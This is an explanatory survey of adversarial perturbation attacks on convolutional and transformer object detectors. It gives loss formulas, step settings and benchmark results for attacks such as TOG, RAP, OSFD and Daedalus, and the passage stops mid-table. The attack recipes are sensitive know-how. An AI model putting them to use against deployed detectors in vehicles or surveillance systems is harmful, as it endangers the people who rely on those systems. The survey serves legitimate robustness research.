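# Adversarial perturbations against transformer-based object detectors

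## How object detectors work and what an adversarial perturbation is

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes around the objects it finds, each with a class label such as "dog" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, video surveillance and medical imaging depend on object detectors. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image that an attacker computes to make the detector miss objects, mislabel them, put their boxes in the wrong place or report objects that are not there. The change is usually too small for a person to notice.

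Researchers developed most of these attacks on convolutional detectors, which predict boxes with layers of small sliding filters. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa et al., 2020) introduced a second design called DETR, short for "detection transformer". The two designs share many components, but an attack written for one may target a component that the other lacks, so it helps to follow a single image through both.

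### A convolutional detector

A photograph of a dog beside a parked car, 800 pixels high and 1066 wide, consists of about 2.56 million numbers, with three colour values per pixel. The detector first passes these numbers through its backbone, a network that turns the image into features. A common choice is ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that developers usually train beforehand on image classification. The backbone outputs a feature map, which is a coarse grid with a long vector of numbers at each position. The stride is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring grid positions.

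*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the classic convolutional detector. With a stride of 16 pixels, it divides the photograph into a grid of 50 by 67 positions. At each position, a small network evaluates nine anchors, which are reference boxes of three sizes and three shapes, for a total of about 30,000. For each anchor, the network outputs an objectness score (how likely the anchor is to contain any object) and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit the object.

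Most anchors cover background such as road or sky, but many cover the same dog. Training encourages the detector to find one object with several anchors, because every anchor whose intersection over union (IoU) with a true box exceeds 0.7 counts as a positive example, and several can exceed it for the same object. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

A procedure called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it beyond a threshold, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. Ren and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7, which left about 2,000 region proposals per image, and at test time they passed the top 300 to a second stage. That stage pools the features inside each proposal and outputs class scores and a refined box. One-stage detectors such as SSD and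 YOLO skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes directly from the feature map. They still produce many candidates, and most versions still need NMS.

### The same image through DETR

DETR also begins with a backbone, which at stride 32 turns the photograph into a grid of 25 by 34 positions, with a vector of 2,048 numbers at each. A further layer cuts each vector to 256 numbers, and the model flattens the grid into a sequence of 850 vectors, called tokens. Flattening loses the layout of the image, so the model adds a positional encoding that marks where each token came from.

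The tokens pass through an encoder of six layers. Each layer applies self-attention, which replaces every token with a mixture of information from all 850, and then a small feed-forward network. Information from the dog's tail can reach the token at its ear in a single layer. When Carion and colleagues removed the encoder, the standard accuracy score, mAP (explained below), fell from 40.6 to 36.7, with a larger drop on large objects. Without the encoder, the decoder works directly from the backbone's features and still reaches about nine tenths of the full model's score.

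The decoder starts from 100 object queries, learned vectors that are the same for every image. In each of six decoder layers, the queries exchange information with one another through self-attention, then gather information from the encoder's 850 tokens through cross-attention. At the end, each query yields either one box with a class or "no object". Images in COCO, the standard detection dataset, contain about seven objects on average, so most queries should return "no object".

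What keeps two queries from reporting the same dog is the way DETR learns. For each training image, the Hungarian algorithm searches for the one-to-one assignment σ between true objects and predictions that minimises

Σᵢ cost(true object i, prediction σ(i)),

where the cost is low if the prediction gives the right class a high probability and its box fits well. The list of true objects is padded with "no object" entries up to 100. If two queries both find the dog, the matching credits one, and the training loss pushes the other towards "no object". Carion and colleagues checked that this works by adding NMS after each decoder layer. It improved the predictions of the first layer, where queries have had no chance to coordinate. After the last layers it cost a little accuracy, because it deleted correct boxes.

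Attacks on anchors, region proposals or NMS therefore have no direct target in DETR. However, a detector that runs without NMS is no longer necessarily a transformer. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes the current YOLO release, which has a one-to-one branch that also runs without NMS.

### Dense and deformable attention

Attention is the operation that most separates the two designs. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (These query vectors exist for every token; the decoder's object queries are a different thing with a similar name.) Stacking the vectors gives the matrices Q, K and V, and the layer computes

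Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a query or key vector. DETR splits its 256 numbers over eight parallel heads, so d is 32. The product QKᵀ compares every token's query with every token's key and gives an 850 by 850 table of scores, the attention logits. The softmax turns each row of the table into positive weights that add up to 1. If there were only three tokens and one row held the scaled logits 2, 0 and 0, the weights would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output for a token is the average of all the value vectors under these weights.

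In dense attention, each token takes in information from every other token, weighted by how well the two match. A change to one part of the image can alter the output at every position, because each row of attention weights is divided among all tokens.

The photograph needs 722,500 attention weights per head in every encoder layer, and doubling the feature map's height and width multiplies that number by 16. DETR therefore works on a coarse map, which lowers its accuracy on small objects. With the same ResNet-50 backbone, Carion and colleagues measured 20.5 mAP on small objects for DETR and 26.6 for an improved Faster R-CNN. On large objects, DETR scored 61.1 and the Faster R-CNN 53.4.

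Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, replaced most of this with a sparse operation. For a query with feature vector z at reference point p in the feature map x, one head computes

DeformAttn(z, p, x) = Σₖ Aₖ · W x(p + Δpₖ), with k running from 1 to K.

Here Δpₖ is an offset from the reference point, x(p + Δpₖ) is the feature at the resulting location (interpolated if that location falls between grid positions), W is a learned matrix, and the weights Aₖ add up to 1. Each query uses only K sampling points, 4 by default. A linear layer computes both the offsets and the weights from z alone, without comparing queries with keys.

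Deformable attention needs little enough computation that a detector can use finer feature maps. Deformable DETR uses four maps, at strides of 8, 16, 32 and 64, which together give about 17,800 tokens for the photograph. Dense attention over all of these tokens would need about 318 million weights per head. Deformable attention needs about 285,000, because each token samples 16 points per head, four on each map. The object queries still use dense attention among themselves.

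The difference matters to an attacker because, under dense attention, a single token can in principle draw weight from all the others. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Corrupting Attention* that queries in deformable attention do not share a common key, so one hijacked token can no longer draw weight from all of them.

### Backbones, and the detectors in use in 2026

A detector's backbone can be chosen separately from the layers after it. Carion and colleagues compared DETR with Faster R-CNN using a ResNet-50 backbone for both, and both scored 42.0 mAP on COCO. Although DETR is called a transformer detector, more than half of its parameters (23.5 million of 41.3 million) are in the ResNet, which is a convolutional network.

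*DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that uses deformable attention and picks starting boxes for its object queries from the encoder's output. Its results show how much the choice of backbone can matter. The detector reached 51.3 mAP with ResNet-50 and 63.2 mAP with the large transformer backbone Swin-L and additional pre-training on the Objects365 dataset. Attack papers often use the Swin-L version.

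| Detector | Backbone | Attention after the backbone | COCO mAP | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (improved) | ResNet-50 | none | 42.0 | Carion and colleagues |
| DETR-R50 | ResNet-50 | dense | 42.0 | Carion and colleagues |
| Deformable DETR | ResNet-50 | deformable | 43.8 | Zhu and colleagues |
| DINO-R50 | ResNet-50 | deformable | 51.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DINO-Swin-L | Swin-L (transformer) | deformable | 63.2 | Zhang and colleagues |

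If a perturbed image ruins Faster R-CNN's detections but barely affects DINO-Swin-L's, the cause could be the encoder-decoder, but it could equally be the backbone, the training data or the size of the model. Comparing the first two rows of the table, or comparing DETR-R50 with DINO-R50, at least rules out the backbone's architecture as an explanation.

Early transformer detectors were too slow for live video. RT-DETR changed that in 2024, according to the survey *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), with an encoder that handles attention within one scale separately from the fusion of different scales. Its successors include D-FINE, which refines a probability distribution over box positions instead of fixed coordinates, and RF-DETR. The latter comes from Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*; its largest version was the first real-time detector above 60 mAP on COCO. RF-DETR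 uses a transformer backbone called DINOv2. (DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 are general-purpose vision models and, despite the name, have nothing to do with the DINO detector.)

Transformer and convolutional detectors now compete at similar speeds. In *GTR*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed several on one graphics card in September 2026. Among the extra-large models, their own GTR took 2.1 milliseconds per image and scored 59.4 mAP, RF-DETR took 3.2 milliseconds and scored 58.6, and YOLO26 took 3.1 milliseconds and scored 56.9. GTR attaches a DETR-style decoder to a backbone without softmax attention. Accuracy can be higher where speed matters less. *DINOv3* (2025) reports about 66 mAP for a DETR-type detector on a frozen backbone with seven billion parameters.

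Research on attacks has not kept pace with newer detectors. The main comparison in Jayasundara and colleagues' August 2026 paper used DETR-R50 and DINO-Swin-L, models from 2020 and 2022. Those results may or may not hold for RF-DETR or GTR, whose layers differ in the places that some attacks target.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has access to the victim model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients, which show how changing each pixel affects the model's errors. A full white-box attacker also knows any defence placed in front of the detector and can recompute the attack to account for it, which makes the attack adaptive.

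A black-box attacker lacks all this and can at most submit images and observe the predictions. One way around this is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they have full access to, and applies the resulting image unchanged to the victim model. Some attacks use several surrogates at once, in the hope that an image that fools all of them will also fool the victim.

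The grey-box case lies between the two. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, give the example of an attacker who knows the victim's architecture but not its parameters or training data. Papers define these categories differently. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, classify all transfer attacks as black-box, including transfer between versions of DETR that differ only in the depth or resolution of their ResNet. That is a broad definition, since the surrogate is very similar to the victim. For a transfer result, the names of the surrogate and the victim are more informative than the black-box or grey-box label.

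### What the attacker may change

Without some limit the attacker could simply paint over the dog. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε on the largest change to any single value in the image:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where δ is the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. A common setting is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. On the familiar scale from 0 to 255, each colour value may move up or down by at most 8 levels. The budget does not limit how many values change, so all 2.56 million may move at once.

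Some attacks limit the perturbation in other ways. The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack has no fixed cap and minimises the total size of the change together with the attack's own objective. Unlike a bounded perturbation, an adversarial patch lets the attacker set pixels to any value, but only inside a confined and visible region. A result for a patch therefore does not imply the same result for a perturbation with ε = 8/255, or vice versa.

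### Computing a perturbation

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, by adjusting the model's parameters. An attack holds the parameters fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the image, y the correct answer, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each value in the image, the direction in which a small change increases the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full budget in that direction.

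According to the paper, such small steps work because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. If a linear function has weights wᵢ, the FGSM step changes its output by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Each term is tiny, but an image has millions of them, all with the same sign.

A gradient is only reliable close to the point where the attacker computes it, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

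xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and the projection Π moves any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest edge. Attacks often start from a random point inside the budget.

If ε is 8 levels and α is 2, a red value in the dog's fur that starts at 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128.

- The random start happens to add 5, so the value begins at 125.
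- In the first step the gradient is positive, meaning that more red raises the loss. The value moves to 127, which is within bounds.
- For the second step the attacker runs the whole altered image through the detector again and computes a new gradient. It is still positive. The value moves to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128.

If the sign had flipped in the second step, the value would have gone back to 125. FGSM would have moved it from 120 directly to 128 or 112, based on a single gradient. Jayasundara and colleagues use the same settings with 10 steps, which is enough to move a value from one edge of its range to the other if the gradient keeps the same sign.

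To investigate how close PGD comes to the worst possible perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses lay close together, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence concerns classifiers of small images, where the loss to maximise is obvious. The choice is less obvious for a detector, because Winter and colleagues split the typical detector loss into terms for classification, localisation and objectness, and an attacker can target any of them. Nazeri and colleagues used only the classification loss when they adapted FGSM and PGD to DETR, while Jayasundara and colleagues dropped the detection loss entirely and ran PGD on the encoder's attention logits. The label "PGD" in a results table therefore identifies the update rule but not what the attack maximised, and a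 detector that withstands PGD on one loss may well be vulnerable when the attack uses a different one.

### Measuring the damage

The standard score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). For one class, say dogs, the evaluation ranks all dog detections in the dataset by confidence. A detection is correct if its IoU with a true dog box reaches a threshold and no earlier detection has been matched to that box. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true dogs found. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose the dataset holds two dogs and the ranked detections are correct, incorrect, correct. Precision is 1 when the first dog is found and 2/3 when the second is found, so the average precision is about 0.83.

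COCO's mAP averages this over 80 classes and ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Some papers instead report the score at a threshold of 0.50 alone, which is much more lenient. The improved Faster R-CNN in the table above scores 42.0 when averaged over all ten thresholds and 62.1 at 0.50 alone.

Because mAP depends on how boxes are ranked by confidence, false boxes with low confidence barely lower it. Carion and colleagues even gained two points of mAP by replacing DETR's "no object" answers with the next most likely class. But mAP can be a poor measure of an attack's effect on a real system that discards every box below a fixed confidence. An attack can barely change mAP and still flood such a system with false alarms, or lower mAP sharply while causing few.

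Attack papers report damage in at least three ways: the mAP that remains, the relative drop from the clean score, and the success rate, which is the share of objects or images on which the attack achieved its aim. No formula converts one into another. Jayasundara and colleagues list clean scores of 42.1 for DETR-R50 and 56.8 for DINO-Swin-L. If an attack reduced both to 10, they would look equally robust by remaining mAP. But DINO would look weaker by relative drop, at 82 percent compared with 76 percent for DETR, although it started out as the better detector.

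An attack can lower mAP sharply and still have a success rate of zero. If an attack shifts every box so that its IoU with the true box falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but changes no labels, detections that used to pass nine of the ten COCO thresholds now pass three, and mAP falls by about two thirds. The attack success rate would be zero whether it counted wrong labels or objects missed at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

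Nazeri and colleagues define the transfer rate as the drop in the victim's score divided by the drop in the surrogate's. An attack that lowers the surrogate's score by 10 points and the victim's by 8 has a transfer rate of 0.8. An attack that lowers them by 40 and 20 points has a rate of only 0.5, yet it does more than twice as much damage to the victim.

Winter and colleagues regard this mixture of measures, along with differing datasets and budgets, as a main reason researchers cannot tell which attacks are strongest. Their benchmark measures localisation and classification errors separately. It also measures how visible each perturbation is, since two attacks with the same ε can look different if one changes every pixel by the maximum amount and the other changes only a few.

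## Attacks designed for convolutional detectors

Most attacks on convolutional detectors update the image much as PGD does. They differ in which part of the detector they try to corrupt, and an attacker can compute each one only on detectors that have that part. Much of the evidence on their white-box strength comes from *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which tested four attacks on the same Faster R-CNN and one of them also on YOLOv3 and SSD. It mainly used PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes, whose scores conventionally use only the lenient IoU threshold of 0.50.

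### Class scores and region proposals

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), one of the first attacks on detectors, comes from Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. Its target is the class scores that Faster R-CNN's second stage gives to region proposals. For each image the attacker pairs every class with a random wrong one, say "dog" with "train", and minimises

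L = Σₙ [ f_correct(x, tₙ) − f_wrong(x, tₙ) ],

where tₙ is the n-th proposal and f is a class score before the softmax. A proposal drops out of the sum once the correct class no longer has its highest score, so later steps work only on the proposals that the detector still labels correctly.

Perturbing the image also changes the proposals. An attack may fool all 300 proposals on the clean image, but the detector may then propose new boxes a few pixels away and classify those correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the NMS threshold inside the region proposal network (RPN) from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the attack, which left about 3,000 proposals per image. With that many proposals, almost any box the detector later proposes is close to one the attack has already covered.

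DAG needs full access to a two-stage detector. It lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone (an older convolutional network) from 69.14 to 5.92. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the perturbation's rows and columns, the score returned to 68.68, so the damage comes from the perturbation's pattern, not its size.

Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP), from Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, intervenes one stage earlier, in the RPN itself. For each proposal j that overlaps a true object and has a confidence sⱼ above 0.4, the attacker minimises

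log(sⱼ) + (Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)².

The logarithm term lowers the confidence, so the RPN stops proposing the object. The squared terms pull the four offsets that fit the box to the object towards an absurd value, τ = 100,000, so any surviving proposal has the wrong position and shape. Because τ is so large, each squared term has a gradient of about 200,000, while the gradient of the logarithm with respect to the raw confidence score is at most 1. The box offsets therefore probably account for nearly all of the attack.

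On 3,000 COCO images, RAP cut the mAP of a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN from 59.2 to 5.1 at a threshold of 0.50. Li and colleagues argued that RAP should also work on unseen detectors, because most two-stage detectors rely on a few standard RPNs. Their results give this limited support, because the same perturbations lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone only from 59.5 to 47.9.

### A trained generator

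DAG and RAP need dozens of passes through the detector for every image. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) introduced the Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), which moves this computation into training. A generator network learns to turn a clean image into a perturbed one in a single pass, while a second network is trained to distinguish the generator's outputs from clean images, which pushes the generator to keep its changes inconspicuous. Chow and colleagues timed UEA at 0.17 seconds per image, including detection, compared with 4.04 for RAP and 7.99 for DAG.

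The generator's training combines DAG's loss with a second loss on the backbone's features:

Σₘ ‖Aₘ ∘ (Fₘ − Rₘ)‖₂.

Here Fₘ is the feature map at layer m, Rₘ is a fixed random map, and Aₘ contains elementwise weights that emphasise positions inside region proposals. Minimising this loss replaces the features of objects with noise. Training the generator requires a two-stage detector, but afterwards the attacker needs only the generator.

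UEA's strength depends on the image size. Chow and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN that takes 600 by 600 images scored 18.07 mAP under UEA, because they had to enlarge the generator's 300 by 300 outputs. At 300 by 300, the detector scored 3.86. This difference may explain why Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, list 5.0 for UEA on Faster R-CNN, a figure they took from earlier work.

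UEA also transferred better than DAG or RAP. Its images, made on Faster R-CNN, lowered the mAP of SSD300 (an SSD with 300 by 300 inputs) from 76.11 to 47.08, while DAG and RAP left it above 75. Chow and colleagues attribute the better transfer to UEA's heavier distortion, so the feature loss may not be the reason. UEA changed some pixel values by about 87 levels out of 255, compared with 6 for DAG and 21 for RAP.

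### Non-maximum suppression

NMS deletes a box only if it overlaps a higher-scoring box. Suppose two candidate boxes for the dog are each 100 by 100 pixels, with one 8 pixels to the right of the other. Their IoU is 0.85, so NMS keeps only one. If an attack shrinks both to 6 by 6 pixels around the same centres, they no longer overlap, and NMS keeps both.

In *Daedalus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) used a perturbation that shrinks the predicted boxes so that NMS fails to remove them, and the detector returns many tiny, densely packed false detections. At the attack's strongest, 99.9 percent of detections were false and mAP fell to 0. They also computed perturbations on several detectors at once to attack models whose parameters are unknown, and showed that the attack works from a printed poster.

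*Phantom Sponges* (2022) aims to slow down NMS. Winter and colleagues describe a loss that rewards sending NMS many candidates with little overlap, while preserving the detections of real objects. NMS may have to compare every pair of surviving boxes, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. The attack uses a single universal perturbation, trained beforehand on a YOLO detector, that works on every image. It lowered YOLOv3's mAP by only 16 percent in Winter and colleagues' benchmark, but mAP is a poor measure of an attack meant to slow the detector down and leave the correct boxes in place.

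### Objectness

Targeted Adversarial Objectness Gradient (TOG) attacks need neither an RPN nor NMS. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, derive them from YOLOv3's training loss. For a 416 by 416 image, YOLOv3 outputs 10,647 candidate boxes, each with an objectness score Cᵢ between 0 and 1, four box coordinates and a probability for each class. Let mᵢ be 1 if candidate i is responsible for a true object and 0 otherwise. The training loss is

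L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log Cᵢ − λ₁ Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) log(1 − Cᵢ) + λ₂ Σᵢ mᵢ (box error)ᵢ + Σᵢ mᵢ (class error)ᵢ,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights.

To make objects vanish, the attacker computes this loss as if the image contained no objects. Every mᵢ is then 0, and three of the four terms disappear:

L_vanish = −λ₁ Σᵢ log(1 − Cᵢ).

The attacker now lowers this loss by changing the image:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓ L_vanish(xᵗ)) ).

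The minus sign replaces PGD's plus because the attacker moves towards a chosen false answer instead of away from the true one. Chow and colleagues used a budget of 0.031, a step size of 0.008 and ten steps, starting from the clean image.

A candidate on the dog with an objectness of 0.95 contributes 3.0 to the sum (leaving out λ₁), and a candidate on the road with an objectness of 0.01 contributes 0.01. The derivative of each contribution with respect to the raw score behind Cᵢ is Cᵢ, so the dog's candidate has 95 times as much influence on the gradient at that point. The attack therefore concentrates on detected objects without needing their locations as input. YOLOv3's final confidence is the objectness multiplied by the class probability. Once the objectness has fallen to 0.05, the confidence cannot exceed 0.05, even if the probability for "dog" is 0.99, and the detector discards the box.

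Reversing the sign gives the fabrication mode. Raising L_vanish pushes all 10,647 objectness scores towards 1, so the detector reports objects all over the image. In the mislabelling mode, the attacker keeps the predicted boxes as the target but changes their classes, for example by relabelling every stop sign as "umbrella". The untargeted mode raises the whole training loss without targeting a particular kind of error.

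The next table gives the mAP remaining after each attack in Chow and colleagues' white-box tests. A dash means the attack needs an RPN, which the detector lacks.

| Attack | YOLOv3 (clean 83.43) | SSD300 (clean 76.11) | Faster R-CNN (clean 67.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | – | – | 3.56 |
| RAP | – | – | 4.78 |
| UEA | – | – | 18.07 |
| TOG, untargeted | 0.56 | 0.86 | 2.64 |
| TOG, vanishing | 0.32 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
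| TOG, fabrication | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.24 |
| TOG, mislabelling (least likely class) | 2.80 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

An attacker with access to the detector's gradients can reduce the mAP of any of the three detectors to almost zero within a budget of 8 levels. A universal version of TOG is weaker but still effective. Chow and colleagues trained one perturbation per detector on 12,800 images, and it left YOLOv3 at 14.16 mAP and SSD300 at 31.80.

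Much of this strength depends on attacking the same model that was used to compute the perturbations. Winter and colleagues computed untargeted TOG perturbations on the YOLOv3 that comes with the attack's code, and its score fell from 78.72 to 1.88 mAP. The same images lowered the score of the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, an open-source library, only from 75.84 to 59.47. TOG's targeted modes left that second detector between 66.87 and 70.24.

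Differences in image resizing could explain part of the gap. When Chow and colleagues resized attacked images from 416 to 384 pixels before passing them to the same YOLOv3, its score rose from 0.56 to 14.93. But even at 352 pixels the score reached only 25.26, so the rest of the gap probably comes from separately trained parameters. If TOG loses most of its effect between two copies of YOLOv3, its failure on a transformer detector would be weak evidence that transformers are robust. A fair test also needs an unseen convolutional detector for comparison.

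### Several surrogates at once

One response to poor transfer is to compute the perturbation on several detectors together. Xie and colleagues tried a simple version in 2017 by adding together the DAG perturbations computed on two backbones. The sum fooled both source detectors almost as well as the separate perturbations had. It was much less effective on a third detector, an R-FCN (also two-stage and convolutional) with a ResNet-101 backbone, whose mAP fell from 78.06 to 71.56.

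Later attacks optimise one perturbation against all the surrogates, in outline by minimising a weighted sum

L = Σₘ wₘ Lₘ(x′),

where Lₘ is the attack loss on surrogate m. Two prominent examples both aim to change an object's label to one that the attacker has chosen. The Context-Aware Transfer Attack (CAA) also takes into account which objects tend to appear together and where, so that the false label fits the rest of the scene. Ensemble-based Black-box Attacks on Dense Prediction (EBAD) adjusts the weights wₘ by repeatedly querying the victim. Despite its name, EBAD needs the value of the victim's loss, which an ordinary user of a detector would not see, and Winter and colleagues therefore class it as grey-box.

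In their benchmark, CAA reduced mAP by 92 percent on YOLOv3 and 96 percent on Faster R-CNN, the two models it used as surrogates. On YOLOX, a newer convolutional detector that was not a surrogate, it reduced mAP by 11 percent. EBAD, tuned to YOLOv3, reduced mAP by 75 percent on YOLOv3 and 12 percent on YOLOX. These figures are for a nominal ε of 30 levels, nearly four times the usual budget, and in CAA this ε limits each step rather than the total change. mAP also understates how much mislabelling attacks change the labels on boxes that remain in place. On YOLOv3, EBAD caused a 51 percent drop in the share of objects both found and correctly labelled, but only a 20 percent drop in the score for finding objects regardless of class.

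### Features inside the network

Another response is to attack something that different detectors share. Relevance Attack on Detectors (RAD) targets the relevance map, which an interpretation method computes to show how much each part of the image contributed to a prediction. According to Winter and colleagues, RAD is based on the idea that these maps have common properties across detectors.

Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD) goes directly to the backbone. Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, maximise

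L = Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ ( Fᵢⱼ(T(x′)) − k · Fᵢⱼ(x) )²,

where Fᵢⱼ is the j-th of Nᵢ feature values at stage i of the backbone, x is the clean image and x′ the perturbed one. T is a small random rotation or resizing followed by a blur, and k is 3. TOG's vanishing loss consists entirely of objectness scores. OSFD's loss contains no objectness, boxes or classes, although the attacker does use the objects' locations to choose the rotations and resizings.

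If a feature on the dog has the value 10 in the clean image, its value in the perturbed image is also about 10 at the start of the attack, and the difference is 10 − 3 × 10 = −20. The squared difference grows as the perturbed value moves further from 30, so the attack pushes that value down. With k = 1, the difference would start near zero and the gradient would give almost no direction.

Around the dog's edge the features are weaker, say 4, and in the background they are close to 0. A rotation can move the 4 to a position where the clean map has 0. The difference there is +4, so the attack pushes the value up. The dog's own features fade while those at its edge grow, and the detector tends to lose the correct box and report several wrong ones nearby. Without T, the 4 would stay where it was, the difference would be 4 − 3 × 4 = −8, and the attack would suppress the edge as well. An ablation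 fits this explanation. Images made on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3 from 52.1 to 4.9 mAP with the transformations, but only to 30.2 without them.

With a budget of 5 levels, Ding and colleagues found that OSFD and TOG both reduced their own surrogates to below 1 mAP, but OSFD was clearly stronger on other detectors. OSFD images made on YOLOv3 lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 62.2 to 12.8, while TOG images lowered it to 37.6. OSFD also transferred well in Winter and colleagues' benchmark, where images made on YOLOv3 cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN by 91 percent and that of YOLOX by 84 percent. Winter and colleagues measured a maximum change of 7 levels at the nominal setting of 5, and found the perturbations easier to see than expected for such a small change.

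Attack settings as well as the choice of loss contribute to the difference between old and new transfer results. Ding and colleagues gave TOG 200 steps, random resizing and momentum, which carries gradients over from earlier steps. With these settings, TOG images made on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's score from 52.1 to 17.3. In Chow and colleagues' earlier tests, the plain ten-step version lowered it only from 83.43 to 79.47, though with a different surrogate backbone.

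A shared backbone design does not guarantee transfer either. Chow and colleagues' Faster R-CNN and SSD300 both used VGG-16, yet TOG images made on Faster R-CNN lowered SSD300's score by only 0.3 points. Shrinking the images from 600 to 300 pixels accounts for some of this, but the shrunken images still lowered Faster R-CNN's own score by 15 points.

### Which of these targets exist in DETR

An image perturbed to attack a component that DETR lacks may still harm DETR's performance, because the perturbation can also corrupt the features that DETR's backbone extracts.

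| Attack | Component targeted | Does it exist in DETR? |
|---|---|---|
| DAG | Class scores of dense region proposals | Class scores yes, for 100 object queries; region proposals no |
| RAP | Region proposal network | No |
| UEA | Backbone features and class scores of region proposals | Backbone yes; region proposals no |
| TOG, vanishing and fabrication | Objectness score | No separate score; the "no object" class plays a similar part |
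| TOG, untargeted | Whole training loss | Yes, in a different form |
| Daedalus | NMS, through box sizes | No |
| Phantom Sponges | NMS, through the number of boxes | No |
| CAA | Class labels and their context, on several surrogates | Yes |
| EBAD | Class labels, on weighted surrogates | Yes |
| RAD | Relevance map | Not a component, but computable in principle |
| OSFD | Backbone features | Yes |

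## How well those attacks transfer to transformer detectors

The table above shows only whether an attacker can compute each attack on DETR. An attacker could instead compute a RAP perturbation on Faster R-CNN, add it to a photo of a dog, and give the photo to DETR. DETR has no region proposal network, but it can process the perturbed photo because it is still an ordinary image. Only a test can show whether DETR still detects the dog.

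Jayasundara and colleagues merge the question of whether attack methods built for convolutional detectors work on transformer detectors with the question of whether perturbations made on one transfer to the other. They infer that these attacks are much less effective on transformer detectors because transformer detectors have no dense objectness map and no NMS. They also cite Nazeri and colleagues as evidence that perturbations transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to the DETR family. But Nazeri and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, trying perturbations made on DETR against Faster R-CNN, and called the analysis preliminary.

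Phantom Sponges aims to slow detectors down by overloading NMS, so it can't achieve this on DETR, which has no NMS. It still lowered DETR's mAP by 18.4 percent in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, slightly more than the 16 percent on YOLOv3, its surrogate. This loss of accuracy is a side effect of altering the image heavily. The biggest change to any colour value averaged about 90 levels.

### A benchmark with seven detectors

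The most direct evidence on finished perturbations comes from the same benchmark, which Winter and colleagues published in February 2026. They tested seven COCO-trained detectors from the MMDetection library on the VOC2007 test images, whose 20 classes also exist in COCO. All scores use the lenient IoU threshold of 0.50.

FCOS is a one-stage convolutional detector that works without anchors. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN to also outline each object. In this benchmark, Mask R-CNN has a Swin-T backbone, the smallest standard Swin, so it is a convolutional detector with a transformer backbone.

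Winter and colleagues computed OSFD, which distorts backbone features, separately on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. CAA and EBAD, which change class labels, were computed on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together. The next table gives the relative drop in mAP, in percent. An asterisk marks a detector that was used to compute the attack, so only the figures without an asterisk measure transfer.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD, tuned to YOLOv3 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
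|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 |
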